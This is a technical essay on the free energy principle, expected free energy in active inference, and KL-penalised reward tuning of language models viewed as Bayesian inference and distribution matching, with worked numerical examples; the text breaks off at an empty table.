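Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent must learn about its surroundings now to predict well in future, so it leaves the room even though its prediction errors rise for a time. They add that the free energy principle is a framework for producing testable models and is not itself a testable hypothesis.

In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. An ascetic and a party-goer have different optimistic expectations because they have different desires, and the theory was supposed to replace desires. Bodily needs alone don't determine what counts as optimistic. People would still want to leave a room with a drip for food and water and a perfect thermostat, even though it met all those needs.

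Curiosity does not fully explain why an agent would leave the dark room either. People reread poems they know by heart, and terminally ill patients take trips that can't improve their predictions for long. An agent driven only by curiosity would also run out of things to learn, and could then go back to the dark room.

Their strongest example concerns pessimism. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to keep watch. But if people act to make their expectations true, expecting to drink too much should make the person drink more. The example counts against any theory in which a single state is both forecast and goal, but not against an agent with a separate preferred distribution. Such an agent can forecast heavy drinking in its model, give it a low preferred probability and act to prevent it. Van de Cruys and colleagues can't use this answer without weakening their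 claim, because they hold that goals and beliefs are not essentially different.

Later defences mostly repeat the 2012 reply. A book review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, uses it against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had revived the objection, and stresses that surprise has to be assessed for each species and individual. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* more usefully distinguishes between agents without preferences, for which the minimum of free energy is the best fit between beliefs and the world, and agents with preferences, for which the minimum also depends on which observations they prefer. In a letter, Klein asks for more than a fit to behaviour; he wants an account of how motivation works in a brain with limited space, speed and energy.

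### Where the preferences have to come from

The reply to the dark-room objection is mathematically correct, since an agent that gives darkness a low enough prior probability will leave the room. Whether the reply explains anything depends on how the agent came to have that prior.

The agent may have learned the prior from its own past observations. Suppose the boiler breaks, the room stays at 17 degrees, and each hour the controller moves its preferred temperature halfway towards its current belief. With equal variances, the gap between the preferred temperature and the reading shrinks by a quarter every hour. After ten hours the preferred temperature is 17.2, and when the boiler works again the pull towards heating is 0.11 instead of 2. By the same process, an agent kept in a dark room for long enough would come to prefer being there.

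Choosing the prior that gives the lowest free energy doesn't solve the problem either. Thornton imagines four robots that film football matches and minimise surprise, each with its own way of assigning probabilities. One takes its probabilities from the image itself, is hardly surprised by a blurred pink blob, and does nothing. Friston answers that only one robot will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. But the idle robot already has very low surprise under its own probabilities, and a designer would reject it because it films badly, which is a different standard. Friston and colleagues never settle this point in the conversation. The philosopher Andy Clark objects that someone must first specify the job and the period over which to judge it, and Friston responds that the job is to minimise free energy over time.

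The reply therefore works only if the preferences come from a source that doesn't depend on what is easy to predict, and if they stay fixed or change much more slowly than beliefs. Natural selection could supply such preferences, because it eliminates animals that don't avoid starvation, however accurately they predict their hunger. An owner who sets a thermostat to 21 degrees also supplies one. Friston says in the same conversation that an agent's priors adjust to minimise free energy, but this can't apply to these preferences within the agent's lifetime, or they would drift as the controller's did.

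With such preferences, minimising surprise is the evidence objective with P* as the model. The principle then describes how an agent pursues its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. Researchers can still derive testable predictions from it if they establish the preferences without using the behaviour they want to explain. For example, a physiologist can measure the range of blood sugar that keeps an animal alive and use it as the prior in a model of how the animal forages, but there is no comparable measurement for the expectation of riding rollercoasters.

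## What does expected free energy add, and is it a free energy?

An agent that plans ahead must score readings it has not taken yet. Most active inference models do this with expected free energy, G, where a lower score is better. This scoring favours informative plans. Advocates of active inference say that this follows from minimising free energy, but critics dispute it.

### Two forms of the same score

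Take a single future time step. Under a given plan, the agent predicts a hidden state s with probability q(s). Its sensors produce an observation o with probability p(o | s), so it predicts o with probability q(o) = Σ q(s) p(o | s). After seeing o, its belief about the state would be q(s | o). G compares the prediction q(s) with a target that combines the preferred distribution over observations with this later belief:

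G = E[ln q(s) − ln (P*(o) q(s | o))],

where the average is over the states and observations that the agent predicts. Splitting the second logarithm gives

G = E[−ln P*(o)] − E[ln q(s | o) − ln q(s)].

The first term is the expected surprise under P*, and the second is the expected information gain. Bayes' rule leads to another form. Since q(s | o) / q(s) = p(o | s) / q(o),

G = E[ln q(o) − ln P*(o)] + E[−ln p(o | s)]

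= KL(q(o) || P*) + E[H(p(o | s))].

Active inference researchers call the first term risk. The second is ambiguity, which control as inference also includes when the state is hidden.

Risk is the divergence objective applied to observations, so G equals the divergence objective plus ambiguity. The plan with the lowest G therefore need not match P*. Suppose P* gives the readings "warm" and "cool" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under one heating setting, a faulty thermometer reads warm 90% of the time, at random. Under another, it always reads warm. The first setting matches P* exactly, so its risk is zero, but its ambiguity is 0.325. The second has no ambiguity and a risk of 0.105, so its G is lower, even though it never produces a cool reading. In general, if observations reveal nothing about hidden states, G equals the expected surprise, and minimising it puts all the probability on the most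 preferred outcome, as the evidence objective does.

The formula treats q(s | o) as the exact posterior, although an agent usually has only an approximate one. Most planners also compute G separately for each time step and add up the results, which can count the same information twice. If a cue reveals which of two equally likely states holds, a plan to look at it twice is credited with 1.39 nats of information, although the agent learns nothing from the second look.

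Some versions of G place the preferences on states instead of observations, and define risk as KL(q(s) || P*(s)). *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but Kenny proves only that the state version is at least as large as the observation version. The gap can be large. Suppose the owner's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a warm room, the room is certainly cold, and a broken thermometer reads warm or cool with equal probability whatever the temperature. The state version has a risk of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and an ambiguity of 0.69, for a total of 3.00. The observation version has the same ambiguity but no risk, because the owner's preferences also imply evenly split readings, so its total is 0.69.

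### A constant signal, a coin and a cue

The objectives differ most clearly when an agent has no preference between two outcomes, so that P* = (0.5, 0.5). Suppose it can watch one of three things: a signal that never changes, a fair coin unrelated to anything else, or a cue that reveals which of two equally likely hidden states holds.

| In nats | Constant signal | Coin | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise (evidence objective) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
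| Risk (divergence objective) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| G | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The evidence objective gives the agent no reason to prefer any of the three. The divergence objective rules out the constant signal, because P* gives both outcomes equal probability, but it rates the coin and the cue equally. Only G ranks the cue above both alternatives, by 0.69 nats. The divergence objective favours unpredictable outcomes whether they are unpredictable because of chance or because of the agent's ignorance, and the ambiguity term in G cancels the preference for chance.

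This result depends on what the modeller counts as a hidden state. If the model treats the face of the coin as a hidden state, watching the coin removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty and has no ambiguity, so the G of watching the coin falls to 0, the same as for the cue. The same happens when an agent sees its state perfectly but chance determines the next state. Ambiguity is then zero everywhere, and G reduces to the divergence objective. G therefore separates chance from ignorance only if the randomness comes from the sensors. Information gain about fixed parameters, such as the bias of a coin, avoids this problem, because an agent that knows the bias has nothing more to learn about it from further tosses. Researchers call this kind of information gain novelty, and information gain about the current state salience.

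G also inherits the free scale of utility. If P* is proportional to e^(αu), minimising G is the same as maximising

E[u] + (information gain) / α,

so a nat of information is worth 1/α units of utility. Supporters of G often argue that it balances exploration and exploitation without an added bonus that someone has to tune. But whoever writes down P* chooses α, and with it the agent's curiosity.

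### Where does the information term come from?

The usual argument for G, as Millidge and colleagues reconstruct it, starts from an agent that always minimises free energy. Such an agent must expect to go on doing so, and should therefore believe in advance that it will choose plans with low free energy in the future. This argument does not settle which formula measures the free energy of the future. The most direct candidate, they argue, keeps the ordinary formula and averages it over the observations that the agent predicts:

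F_future = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s)],

where p̃ is the model that includes the agent's preferences. G has q(s), the belief before the observation, in place of q(s | o), the belief after it. The difference between the two formulas is exactly the information gain:

G = F_future − information gain.

On this account, G contains the information term because it is defined that way, not because the term follows from extending free energy into the future.

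Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and Millidge and colleagues check whether the two candidates keep this property. If "error" stands for the expected divergence of the agent's approximate posterior from the exact one, then

F_future = E[−ln P*(o)] + error

G = E[−ln P*(o)] + error − information gain.

F_future is never less than the expected surprise, but G is an upper bound on the expected surprise only while the error is larger than the information gain. Good inference shrinks the error, and an agent that minimises G looks for information, so G will usually be below the expected surprise. Minimising G can also widen the gap. For the cue, with exact inference, the expected surprise is 0.69 and G is 0.

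The paper also claims that F_future discourages exploration. It writes F_future as −E[ln p̃(o | s)] plus the information gain, so information counts against an action, much as large changes of belief count against an explanation in ordinary perception. Whether this penalty affects the agent's choice depends on how the preferences enter the model. If they replace the sensor model, so that p̃(o | s) is 0.5 for both outcomes, the cue scores 1.39 and the other two displays score 0.69, so the agent avoids the cue. If the model instead combines P*(o) with the exact posterior, as G does, the first term falls by as much as the information gain rises, and all three displays score 0.69. In that case F_future is the evidence objective, which neither rewards nor penalizes information.

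Millidge and colleagues don't object to using G in practice. They accept that exploring can pay off later, and that G approaches the expected surprise as the agent runs out of things to learn. As a replacement with a clearer justification, they propose the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, for states and observations together:

KL(q(o, s) || P*(o) q(s | o)).

For an observation that the agent has already made, this reduces to variational free energy, so a single objective could cover both perception and planning. It also contains the same information gain term as G, and the paper concludes that agents using it will explore in the same way, but the three displays contradict this. Because q(o, s) = q(o) q(s | o), the factor q(s | o) cancels and leaves only the risk, KL(q(o) || P*), which is 0 for both the coin and the cue.

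*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) reaches the same result from the other direction. Kouw adds the sensor distribution that G lacks, which turns G into a proper variational free energy, and finds that the ambiguity term disappears. So the ambiguity term, which makes G prefer the cue to the coin, also prevents G from being a divergence.

### Recovering G from inference, or doing without it

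Nuijten and colleagues keep the ordinary form of variational free energy and change the model. As well as a preference distribution over states, they multiply the model by three factors that they call epistemic priors. With u for a plan and θ for the model's unknown parameters, the factors are proportional to

exp(H[q(s | u)]) for plans,

exp(−E[H(q(o | s, θ))]) for states,

exp(KL(q(θ | o, s) || q(θ | s))) for observations and states together.

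These favour plans that leave many future states possible, states with predictable observations, and observations from which the agent learns about the parameters. The free energy of the enlarged model is then the expected value of G plus a complexity term, the divergence of q from the original model. If the agent's predictions under each plan agree with the original model, the best distribution over plans is proportional to p(u) e^(−G(u)), where p(u) is the prior over plans.

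Unlike ordinary priors, these factors depend on q, the result of the inference, so adjusting q also changes what the free energy compares it with. Gottwald and Braun found the same dependence in the usual formulation of active inference. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge it and describe the task as finding a fixed point, a q that is optimal under the priors it generates. Their optimiser converged reliably in every environment they tried, but the general guarantees for variational inference assume a fixed model. The free energy here does not bound the surprise under any fixed model, and a standard mean field update could raise it. The constants that would make the factors sum to 1 also depend on q, so the result is exact only for unnormalised factors.

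The same method could turn almost any score into a prior. Reversing the sign in the third factor would produce an agent that avoids learning about its parameters but still minimises a variational free energy of its own enlarged model. The construction therefore shows that standard variational tools can compute plans with low G, which is useful in large problems. It doesn't show that an agent that minimises free energy has to seek information. Nuijten and colleagues say that they chose the priors to produce G, not to express intuitive beliefs.

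Kouw leaves the model alone and adds a constraint. He starts from the Bethe free energy, a form of variational free energy that breaks up into local terms on a graph of linked variables, so that an agent can minimise it by passing messages. Without the constraint, his agent minimises the expected surprise plus a penalty for departing from its prior over actions. The constraint requires the average information gain to be at least as large as the entropy of P*. The solution is

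q(u) ∝ p(u) exp(Σ {E[ln P*(o)] + γ × information gain}),

where the sum is over future time steps. The multiplier γ is zero if the agent would gather enough information anyway, and otherwise rises until the agent meets the requirement. When γ = 1, the solution is exactly the one that G gives.

The constraint does not favour γ = 1, so the derivation makes G one member of a family. The threshold is also a choice. The entropy of P* measures how indifferent the agent is, so an agent with no preference about its position or heading has to gather more information for that reason alone. In one of Kouw's experiments, no plan could reach the threshold, so the multiplier rose to its cap of 1,000, giving information a thousand times the weight it has in G.

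Kenny proposes dropping G. He shows that the standard formula for it relies on two approximations. The first treats the belief after an observation as equal to the belief before it, and the second replaces the agent's model with P*(o) q(s | o). If both held, states and observations would be independent, and the information gain would be zero. In the cue example, the derivation would have to assume that the agent learns nothing by looking, yet it concludes that looking is worth 0.69 nats. One can still define G by the formula, but G is then no longer the average of a future free energy.

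Without either approximation, Kenny finds that the average is

KL(q(s) || p(s)) + H(q(o)),

where p is the agent's model with its preferences built in. If the model has no preference among the three displays, the first term is the same for all of them, and the second is 0 for the constant signal and 0.69 for the coin and the cue. An agent that minimised this version would watch the constant signal, much like the agent in the dark room.

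Kenny's own criterion drops the entropy and keeps the divergence. The same criterion then applies to both perception and action, and no mean field update can raise it. He expects that lowering it will tend to increase the information gain, but notes that nothing guarantees this. It has no such effect with the three displays, because the divergence depends only on the states the agent predicts, and those are the same whichever display it watches. Kenny says experiments are needed to find out whether adding an entropy term would help an agent plan.

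### Mazes with a cue

Nuijten and colleagues tested their method in three environments. The first was a T-maze, a standard test in active inference, where the reward is in the left or right arm and a cue below the junction shows which. The others were the variant of the knob environment and the grid world with a key and a locked door where the planning entropy term had given mixed results. The methods they compared included standard active inference, which scores fixed plans by G, and sophisticated inference, a version that recursively works out how the agent's beliefs and actions would change after future observations.

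| Method | T-maze: cue visited / success | Knob environment: cue visited / success | Key and door: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 89% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% / 100% | 100% / 94% | not run |
| Standard active inference | 100% / 100% | 66% / 61% | not run |
| Planning entropy term only | 0% / 52% | 0% / 17% | 89% |
| Marginal inference | 0% / 48% | 0% / 0% | 4% |

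The existing active inference methods could not run in the third environment because they have to list every state and observation. In this environment, which has no separate cue to visit, the epistemic priors made no difference to the success rate, and the agent that used them took an average of 31 steps instead of 27.

In the knob environment, leaving the cue puts the agent in a random location, so a fixed plan fails. Nuijten and colleagues attribute their method's advantage there to its use of policies. In their formula, however, these policies depend on the agent's location and the knob, not on what the cue showed. The agent can therefore plan how to respond to where it lands, but not how to respond to the cue. It visits the cue because G rewards the information, and it uses that information only when it plans again.

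Kouw also used a T-maze, with 200 trials of three steps each. The better arm gave a reward 98% of the time and a loss otherwise, the worse arm did the reverse, and visiting the cue showed which arm was better. The planner that used G and the planner with the information constraint both went to the cue first and then to the correct arm in every trial. The third planner, Q-MDP, reached the correct arm in 82% of trials. Q-MDP calculates the value of each action as though the agent knew the true state, then averages these values over the agent's current belief. This amounts to assuming that uncertainty will disappear whatever the agent does, so Q-MDP gives information no value.

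Beating Q-MDP therefore shows that valuing information helps in this maze, but not that an agent needs a separate term for information value. A stronger test would compare the agent with a Bayes-optimal planner, which plans exactly over beliefs to maximise only expected reward. Neither Kouw nor Nuijten and colleagues ran this comparison.

In Kouw's T-maze, we can work out the exact planner's choice by hand. Let a reward count 1 and a loss −1. Going to the cue first earns nothing on the first step and an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on each of the other two, for a total of 1.92. Trying an arm first earns an average of 0 on that step. Even if the agent can then switch arms, its total is about 1.84, because the first result identifies the better arm only 98% of the time. The exact planner would therefore visit the cue first and earn the same average total as the planner that used G. In Nuijten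 and colleagues' first two environments, the agents with epistemic priors earned the highest reward available, which an exact planner would also earn.

### Information for its own sake

A simple bet shows where G and an exact planner differ. An agent can bet on which of two equally likely states holds. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0, and checking a cue that reveals the state costs 0.1. The exact planner calculates an expected payoff of 0.5 for betting without the cue and 0.9 for checking it first, so it checks the cue.

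Standard active inference scores fixed plans, so "look, then bet left" has an expected utility of only 0.4, which is 0.1 less than a blind bet. The agent looks only if information gain makes up the difference. The payoff also reveals the state, so a blind bet gets credit for 0.69 nats. Looking first gets that credit twice, because the planner scores each step separately. The extra credit is worth 0.69 / α, so the agent looks only if α is below 6.9. At α = 10 it bets blind, although it would have won almost twice as much on average by looking, even after paying for the cue. At α = 1 it looks, but it would also pay up to 0.69 for a cue about a state unrelated to the bet, whereas the exact planner would pay nothing for that cue.

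*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) gives a general result for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard models of planning with hidden states. It assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and makes exact inferences, and it takes the limit in which preferences are so strong that information gain has no weight of its own. In that limit, standard active inference maximises reward if only one step remains, but not over longer horizons, while sophisticated inference does so over any finite horizon. In the bet, sophisticated inference would foresee following the cue and would choose to look, whatever the value of α. The paper adds that the published algorithm for sophisticated inference does not generally make exact inferences, so the reward it earns in practice depends on their accuracy. The result supports recursive planning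 over beliefs, but it does not support the information term as a way of earning more reward, because it holds in the limit where that term stops mattering.

Kouw's second experiment shows how much an agent's behavior can depend on how its preferences are written down. In a grid with two possible goals, the cue was at the end of a dead-end corridor, several steps out of the way. P* assigned a probability of 0.998 to a reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to getting nothing. A step without a reward was therefore as bad as a loss, with a surprise of 6.91 nats, while a blind gamble on one of the goals had an average surprise of 3.45 nats. Each look at the cue could supply at most 0.69 nats, too little to justify the delay. The planner that used G never visited the cue and reached the correct goal in 45% of 200 trials.

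When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was worse than getting nothing, the same planner visited the cue in every trial and reached the correct goal in all but one. Under the original preferences, the planner with the information constraint also visited the cue in every trial, but it reached the correct goal in 84% of them. In the rest, it stayed in the corridor, where its six-step plans were too short to reach either goal.

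In Kouw's third experiment, the agents sought information that they could not use. In each of 200 trials, an agent could take either a path to a cue that showed where the reward was or a path to a gate with an unknown destination. It remembered what it learned about the gate from one trial to the next. The agent with the information constraint tried the gate in each of the first 29 trials and, without the cue, found the reward in 34% of them. It then went to the cue and found the reward in every remaining trial, which brought its overall success rate to 90.5%. An agent that used G, including the novelty of the gate, last tried the gate in trial 15 and found the reward in 95.5% of all trials. A third agent, which knew from the start where the gate led, went to the cue and found the reward in every trial.

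The cue alone was enough for a perfect score, so learning about the gate could not have increased the agents' reward. An exact planner over beliefs would have ignored the gate from the first trial. The agent that used G missed the reward nine times.

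## What happens when a fitted generative model is tuned towards a reward?

In active inference, a modeller writes the agent's preferences into the generative model before the agent acts. Developers of large language models start with a model fitted to text by maximum likelihood, then tune it to produce texts with a higher reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, which the developers train to predict which of two texts people prefer. The tuned model's probabilities depend on both the data and a preference.

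### The reward-tilted distribution

Let Q_0 be the fitted model, Q the model during tuning and r(x) the reward for text x. The usual objective is to maximise

E_Q[r(x)] − β KL(Q || Q_0),

where β > 0 is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence from the fitted model. To find the optimum, define

Q*(x) = Q_0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q_0(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln [Q*(x) / Q_0(x)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

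E_Q[r(x)] − β KL(Q || Q_0) = β ln Z − β KL(Q || Q*).

Only the last divergence depends on Q, so the optimum is Q = Q*. The 2026 paper *Exponential families from a single KL identity* traces this result to Todorov's and Kappen's work on KL control and says language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a model can give three replies to a prompt, with Q_0 = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

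| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Average reward | KL from Q_0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.962 | 1.96 | 2.11 | 0.17 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0 |

Tuning can increase diversity. At β = 1 the entropy rises because replies that were rare before tuning have higher rewards, but at β = 0.25 almost all the probability is on one reply.

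Wentworth's rule is the special case in which Q_0 is uniform and α = 1/β. In general, the preferred distribution over replies depends on the fitted model Q_0 as well as the reward. A developer can still make any distribution P the preferred one by setting the reward to β ln [P(x) / Q_0(x)], as long as Q_0 gives some probability to everything P includes. For an even split between the three replies at β = 1, the rewards would be −0.74, 0.51 and 1.20. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to recover a mixture of two bell curves exactly.

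### Tuning as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for Q* as Bayes' rule. The fitted model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of success, as it is in control as inference, and Q* is the posterior. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example leaves Q* unchanged and turns the exponentials at β = 1 into success probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying these by Q_0 and normalising gives the second row of the table. At β = 0.25, each probability is raised to the fourth power, so the update is as strong as observing four independent successes.

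If r(x) is the log probability that a text x is inoffensive, then Q* at β = 1 is the fitted model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. For a hard rule, such as a ban on swearing, a developer can generate texts from the fitted model and discard those that break the rule, which samples from the posterior without further training.

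The objective in plain reward maximisation doesn't include a prior. Like the evidence objective, it is highest when the model puts all the probability on the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that the model would collapse onto that text even if training explored every text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

If several texts tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, but training can still favour one. Suppose three replies have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 1, 1 and 0, so the average reward is 0.9. Language models usually compute probabilities by exponentiating and normalising a score for each option. If each reply has its own score, the gradient of the average reward with respect to that score is the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The gradient is 0.06 for the first reply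 and 0.03 for the second, so training makes the first even more likely relative to the second.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, since reward maximisation alone degenerates and other divergence-based methods work without reinforcement learning. This is a good argument for having a penalty, but a weak penalty can still leave very little diversity, as the row for β = 0.25 shows.

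They also mention that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from Q_0, which their account does not yet explain. The formula for Q* explains part of this. If rewards under Q_0 follow a bell curve with variance σ², tilting raises the average by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). But this relationship holds across the optima for different values of β, and a single training run need not pass through those optima.

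*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that the Bayesian result describes training that has converged. In practice, developers can also limit the divergence by stopping early. In experiments the paper cites, an explicit KL penalty produced a higher reward-model score than early stopping at the same divergence, but no higher true reward.

### Why text is a special case

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, appending the token always leads to the same new state. The probability of a text is therefore the product of the model's own token probabilities, and suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution over texts. For Q* they are

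Q*(token | text) = Q_0(token | text) × V(text + token) / V(text),

where V is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways Q_0 would complete the text. V is a backward message of the kind used in control as inference.

This changes if a user replies, or a search tool returns a result, before the reward arrives. Suppose an assistant can answer plainly, for a reward of 1, or make a joke. Half of users laugh at the joke, for a reward of 3, and half take offence, for a reward of −3. Q_0 gives each option a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Tilting whole conversations gives the joke a probability of 0.79, because it overstates the chance of a lucky outcome, as conditioning on success did with the gambles. With users' behaviour held fixed, the best policy makes the joke with probability 0.27.

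The penalised objective can still be used, because the users' probabilities are the same under Q and Q_0 and cancel in the divergence, but its optimum is no longer the posterior over whole conversations. Methods that give the same result on single texts can therefore give different results on dialogue. Fitting the assistant's turns to sampled conversations weighted by exp(r/β) makes the assistant joke 79% of the time, while penalised reward training makes it joke 27% of the time.

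### Different routes to the same target

For single texts, reward training with a KL penalty samples from the current model and reduces KL(Q || Q*). In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) reduce the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(Q* || Q), as in the forecaster's problem. They first define the target, then draw texts from a model and weight each one by its target probability divided by its sampling probability. Raising the log-likelihood of the weighted texts reduces this divergence.

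If 100 samples from Q_0 contain 70, 20 and 10 of the three replies, the weighted counts at β = 1 are 35, 27 and 37. At β = 0.25, the ten samples of reply 3 carry 96% of the weight, so the estimates become noisy. To reduce this noise, Khalifa and colleagues switch to sampling from the model being trained once it is closer to the target.

Their method can also target how often a feature appears in the output. A GPT-2 model tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time, and the goal was 50%. The distribution closest to Q_0 that meets this goal multiplies the weight of every biography of a woman by e^λ, where λ = ln(0.926 / 0.074) = 2.53. A reward of 2.53 for each such biography, with β = 1, gives the same target distribution. In the experiment, training raised the share to about 36%, still well short of 50%.

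In another test, they drew 10,000 samples from models tuned to write very positive text. Each sentence they list from their own method appeared only once. When they used the target's unnormalised probability as a reward to maximise, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did little better with a KL penalty, as two sentences made up 80% of its samples.

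In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) compared four divergences for fitting a language model to a target distribution: the KL divergence in each direction, total variation, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of each distribution from an even mixture of the two.

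Most of the experiments used a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. When the reward was for positive sentiment, reducing KL(Q || Q*) produced the most positive text but low diversity, and the other three divergences stayed high. When the text had to contain a particular word, reducing KL(Q* || Q) did worst, even as measured by KL(Q* || Q), probably because the weights were so variable. Reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced reward and diversity well in every experiment. The differences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

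Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build objects step by step and aim to produce each one in proportion to a positive score. *Trajectory balance* (2022) trains them with a squared error. In general an object can have several construction paths, so the network must also learn how to divide probability among them. A text has only one path, and *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) notes that this step is unnecessary for such tree structures. With Q_0 exp(r/β) as the score, the error for a text is

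[ln Z + ln Q(x) − ln Q_0(x) − r(x)/β]²,

where Z is now a number that the network learns. In the three-reply example at β = 1, with Q = Q_0 and the correct Z, the brackets contain 0.68, −0.32 and −1.32. Training therefore makes reply 1 less probable and reply 3 more probable. At Q* all three errors are zero.

If the samples come from Q itself, the expected gradient equals that of KL(Q || Q*) up to a constant factor. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) explains that the methods then differ only in how they reduce gradient noise. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) adds that the squared error also works with samples from other sources without reweighting, whereas the KL gradient needs weights, which are usually noisy.

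| Method | Source of samples | What training reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training with a KL penalty | current model | KL(Q \|\| Q*) |
| Fitting to reweighted samples | any model that covers the target | KL(Q* \|\| Q) |
| GFlowNet on its own samples | current model | KL(Q \|\| Q*), in expectation |
| GFlowNet on other samples | any source | squared error in log probability |

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) was an early application of GFlowNet training to a language model, one with six billion parameters. When trained on ten labelled examples, the model classified sentences as subjective or objective 10.9 percentage points more accurately than it did with supervised tuning.

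The order of the KL arguments may also affect what a model forgets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reward training loses fewer old skills than supervised tuning, although one might expect it to lose more because it reduces the mode-seeking KL(Q || Q*). Supervised tuning can take probability from old behaviour to cover new examples, while reward training can shift the outputs it samples and leave the rest unchanged.

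### Is KL-penalised tuning built to collapse?

A better approximation of Q* doesn't help if Q* itself has little diversity, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is common. For any two texts x and y,

ln [Q*(x) / Q*(y)] = ln [Q_0(x) / Q_0(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)] / β.

If Q_0 gives two texts the same probability, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward text about 10^43 times as probable as the other at β = 0.001, a commonly used value. If the rewards are equal, as when a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same as under Q_0, whatever the value of β. For example, a correct solution that was 15 times less probable than another before tuning is still 15 times less probable afterwards.

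*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, arguing that the model cannot collapse because Q* gives some probability to every text that has some probability under Q_0. The proof is correct, but in practice sampling from a model will never produce a text with a probability of 10^−43.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They used several values of β and several random seeds. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured.

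This is more collapse than the formula predicts. At the optimum, the model would keep its original odds between 1 and 2, so a run that ends with only 2s has moved away from the optimum. The cause must be the training process, perhaps the self-reinforcing gradient described above, and not the objective alone.

Their remedy, called MARA, changes the rewards of all texts above a chosen quality threshold. It takes the good text z that Q_0 makes most probable and gives every good text y the reward

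r(z) + β ln [Q_0(z) / Q_0(y)].

Every good text then has the same probability in the target. If replies 2 and 3 count as good and β = 0.25, reply 3's reward falls from 2 to 1.17, and the target becomes (0.03, 0.48, 0.48). The method therefore removes any preference among texts above the threshold, which makes sense only if the differences in their rewards don't matter.

In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also tuned Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended questions and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. The average was 4.01 before tuning, 3.88 after RLOO, a standard method, and 4.14 after MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. A second measure, based on differences in meaning, fell from 0.220 before tuning to 0.192 with RLOO and 0.186 with MARA. The evidence that MARA increases diversity is therefore weaker on realistic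 tasks than in the number task.

Reversing the penalty to KL(Q_0 || Q) does not turn the method into one that reduces KL(Q* || Q). It produces a different target,

Q(x) = β Q_0(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three replies at β = 0.25, this gives (0.09, 0.05, 0.86), so reply 1 keeps much more probability than under Q*. With equal rewards, however, the original ratios again stay the same.

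To prevent mode collapse, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. A KL penalty is then needed only to keep the model close to Q_0. As printed, the new reward term is the same for every model, because Σ Q(x) × r(x)/Q(x) = Σ r(x), so it has an effect only if training treats the denominator as a fixed number. In that case, the target without the penalty is proportional to r and ignores Q_0, which is risky for text. If one good reply has a reward of 1 and a million poor ones have 0.001 each, the good reply gets only 0.1% of the probability.

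### Distribution matching for reasoning models

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the GFlowNet error to models that solve problems through long chains of reasoning. Its starting target is Q_0 exp(15r), which corresponds to β = 1/15 in the notation used here. The paper compared the method with PPO and with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

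| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
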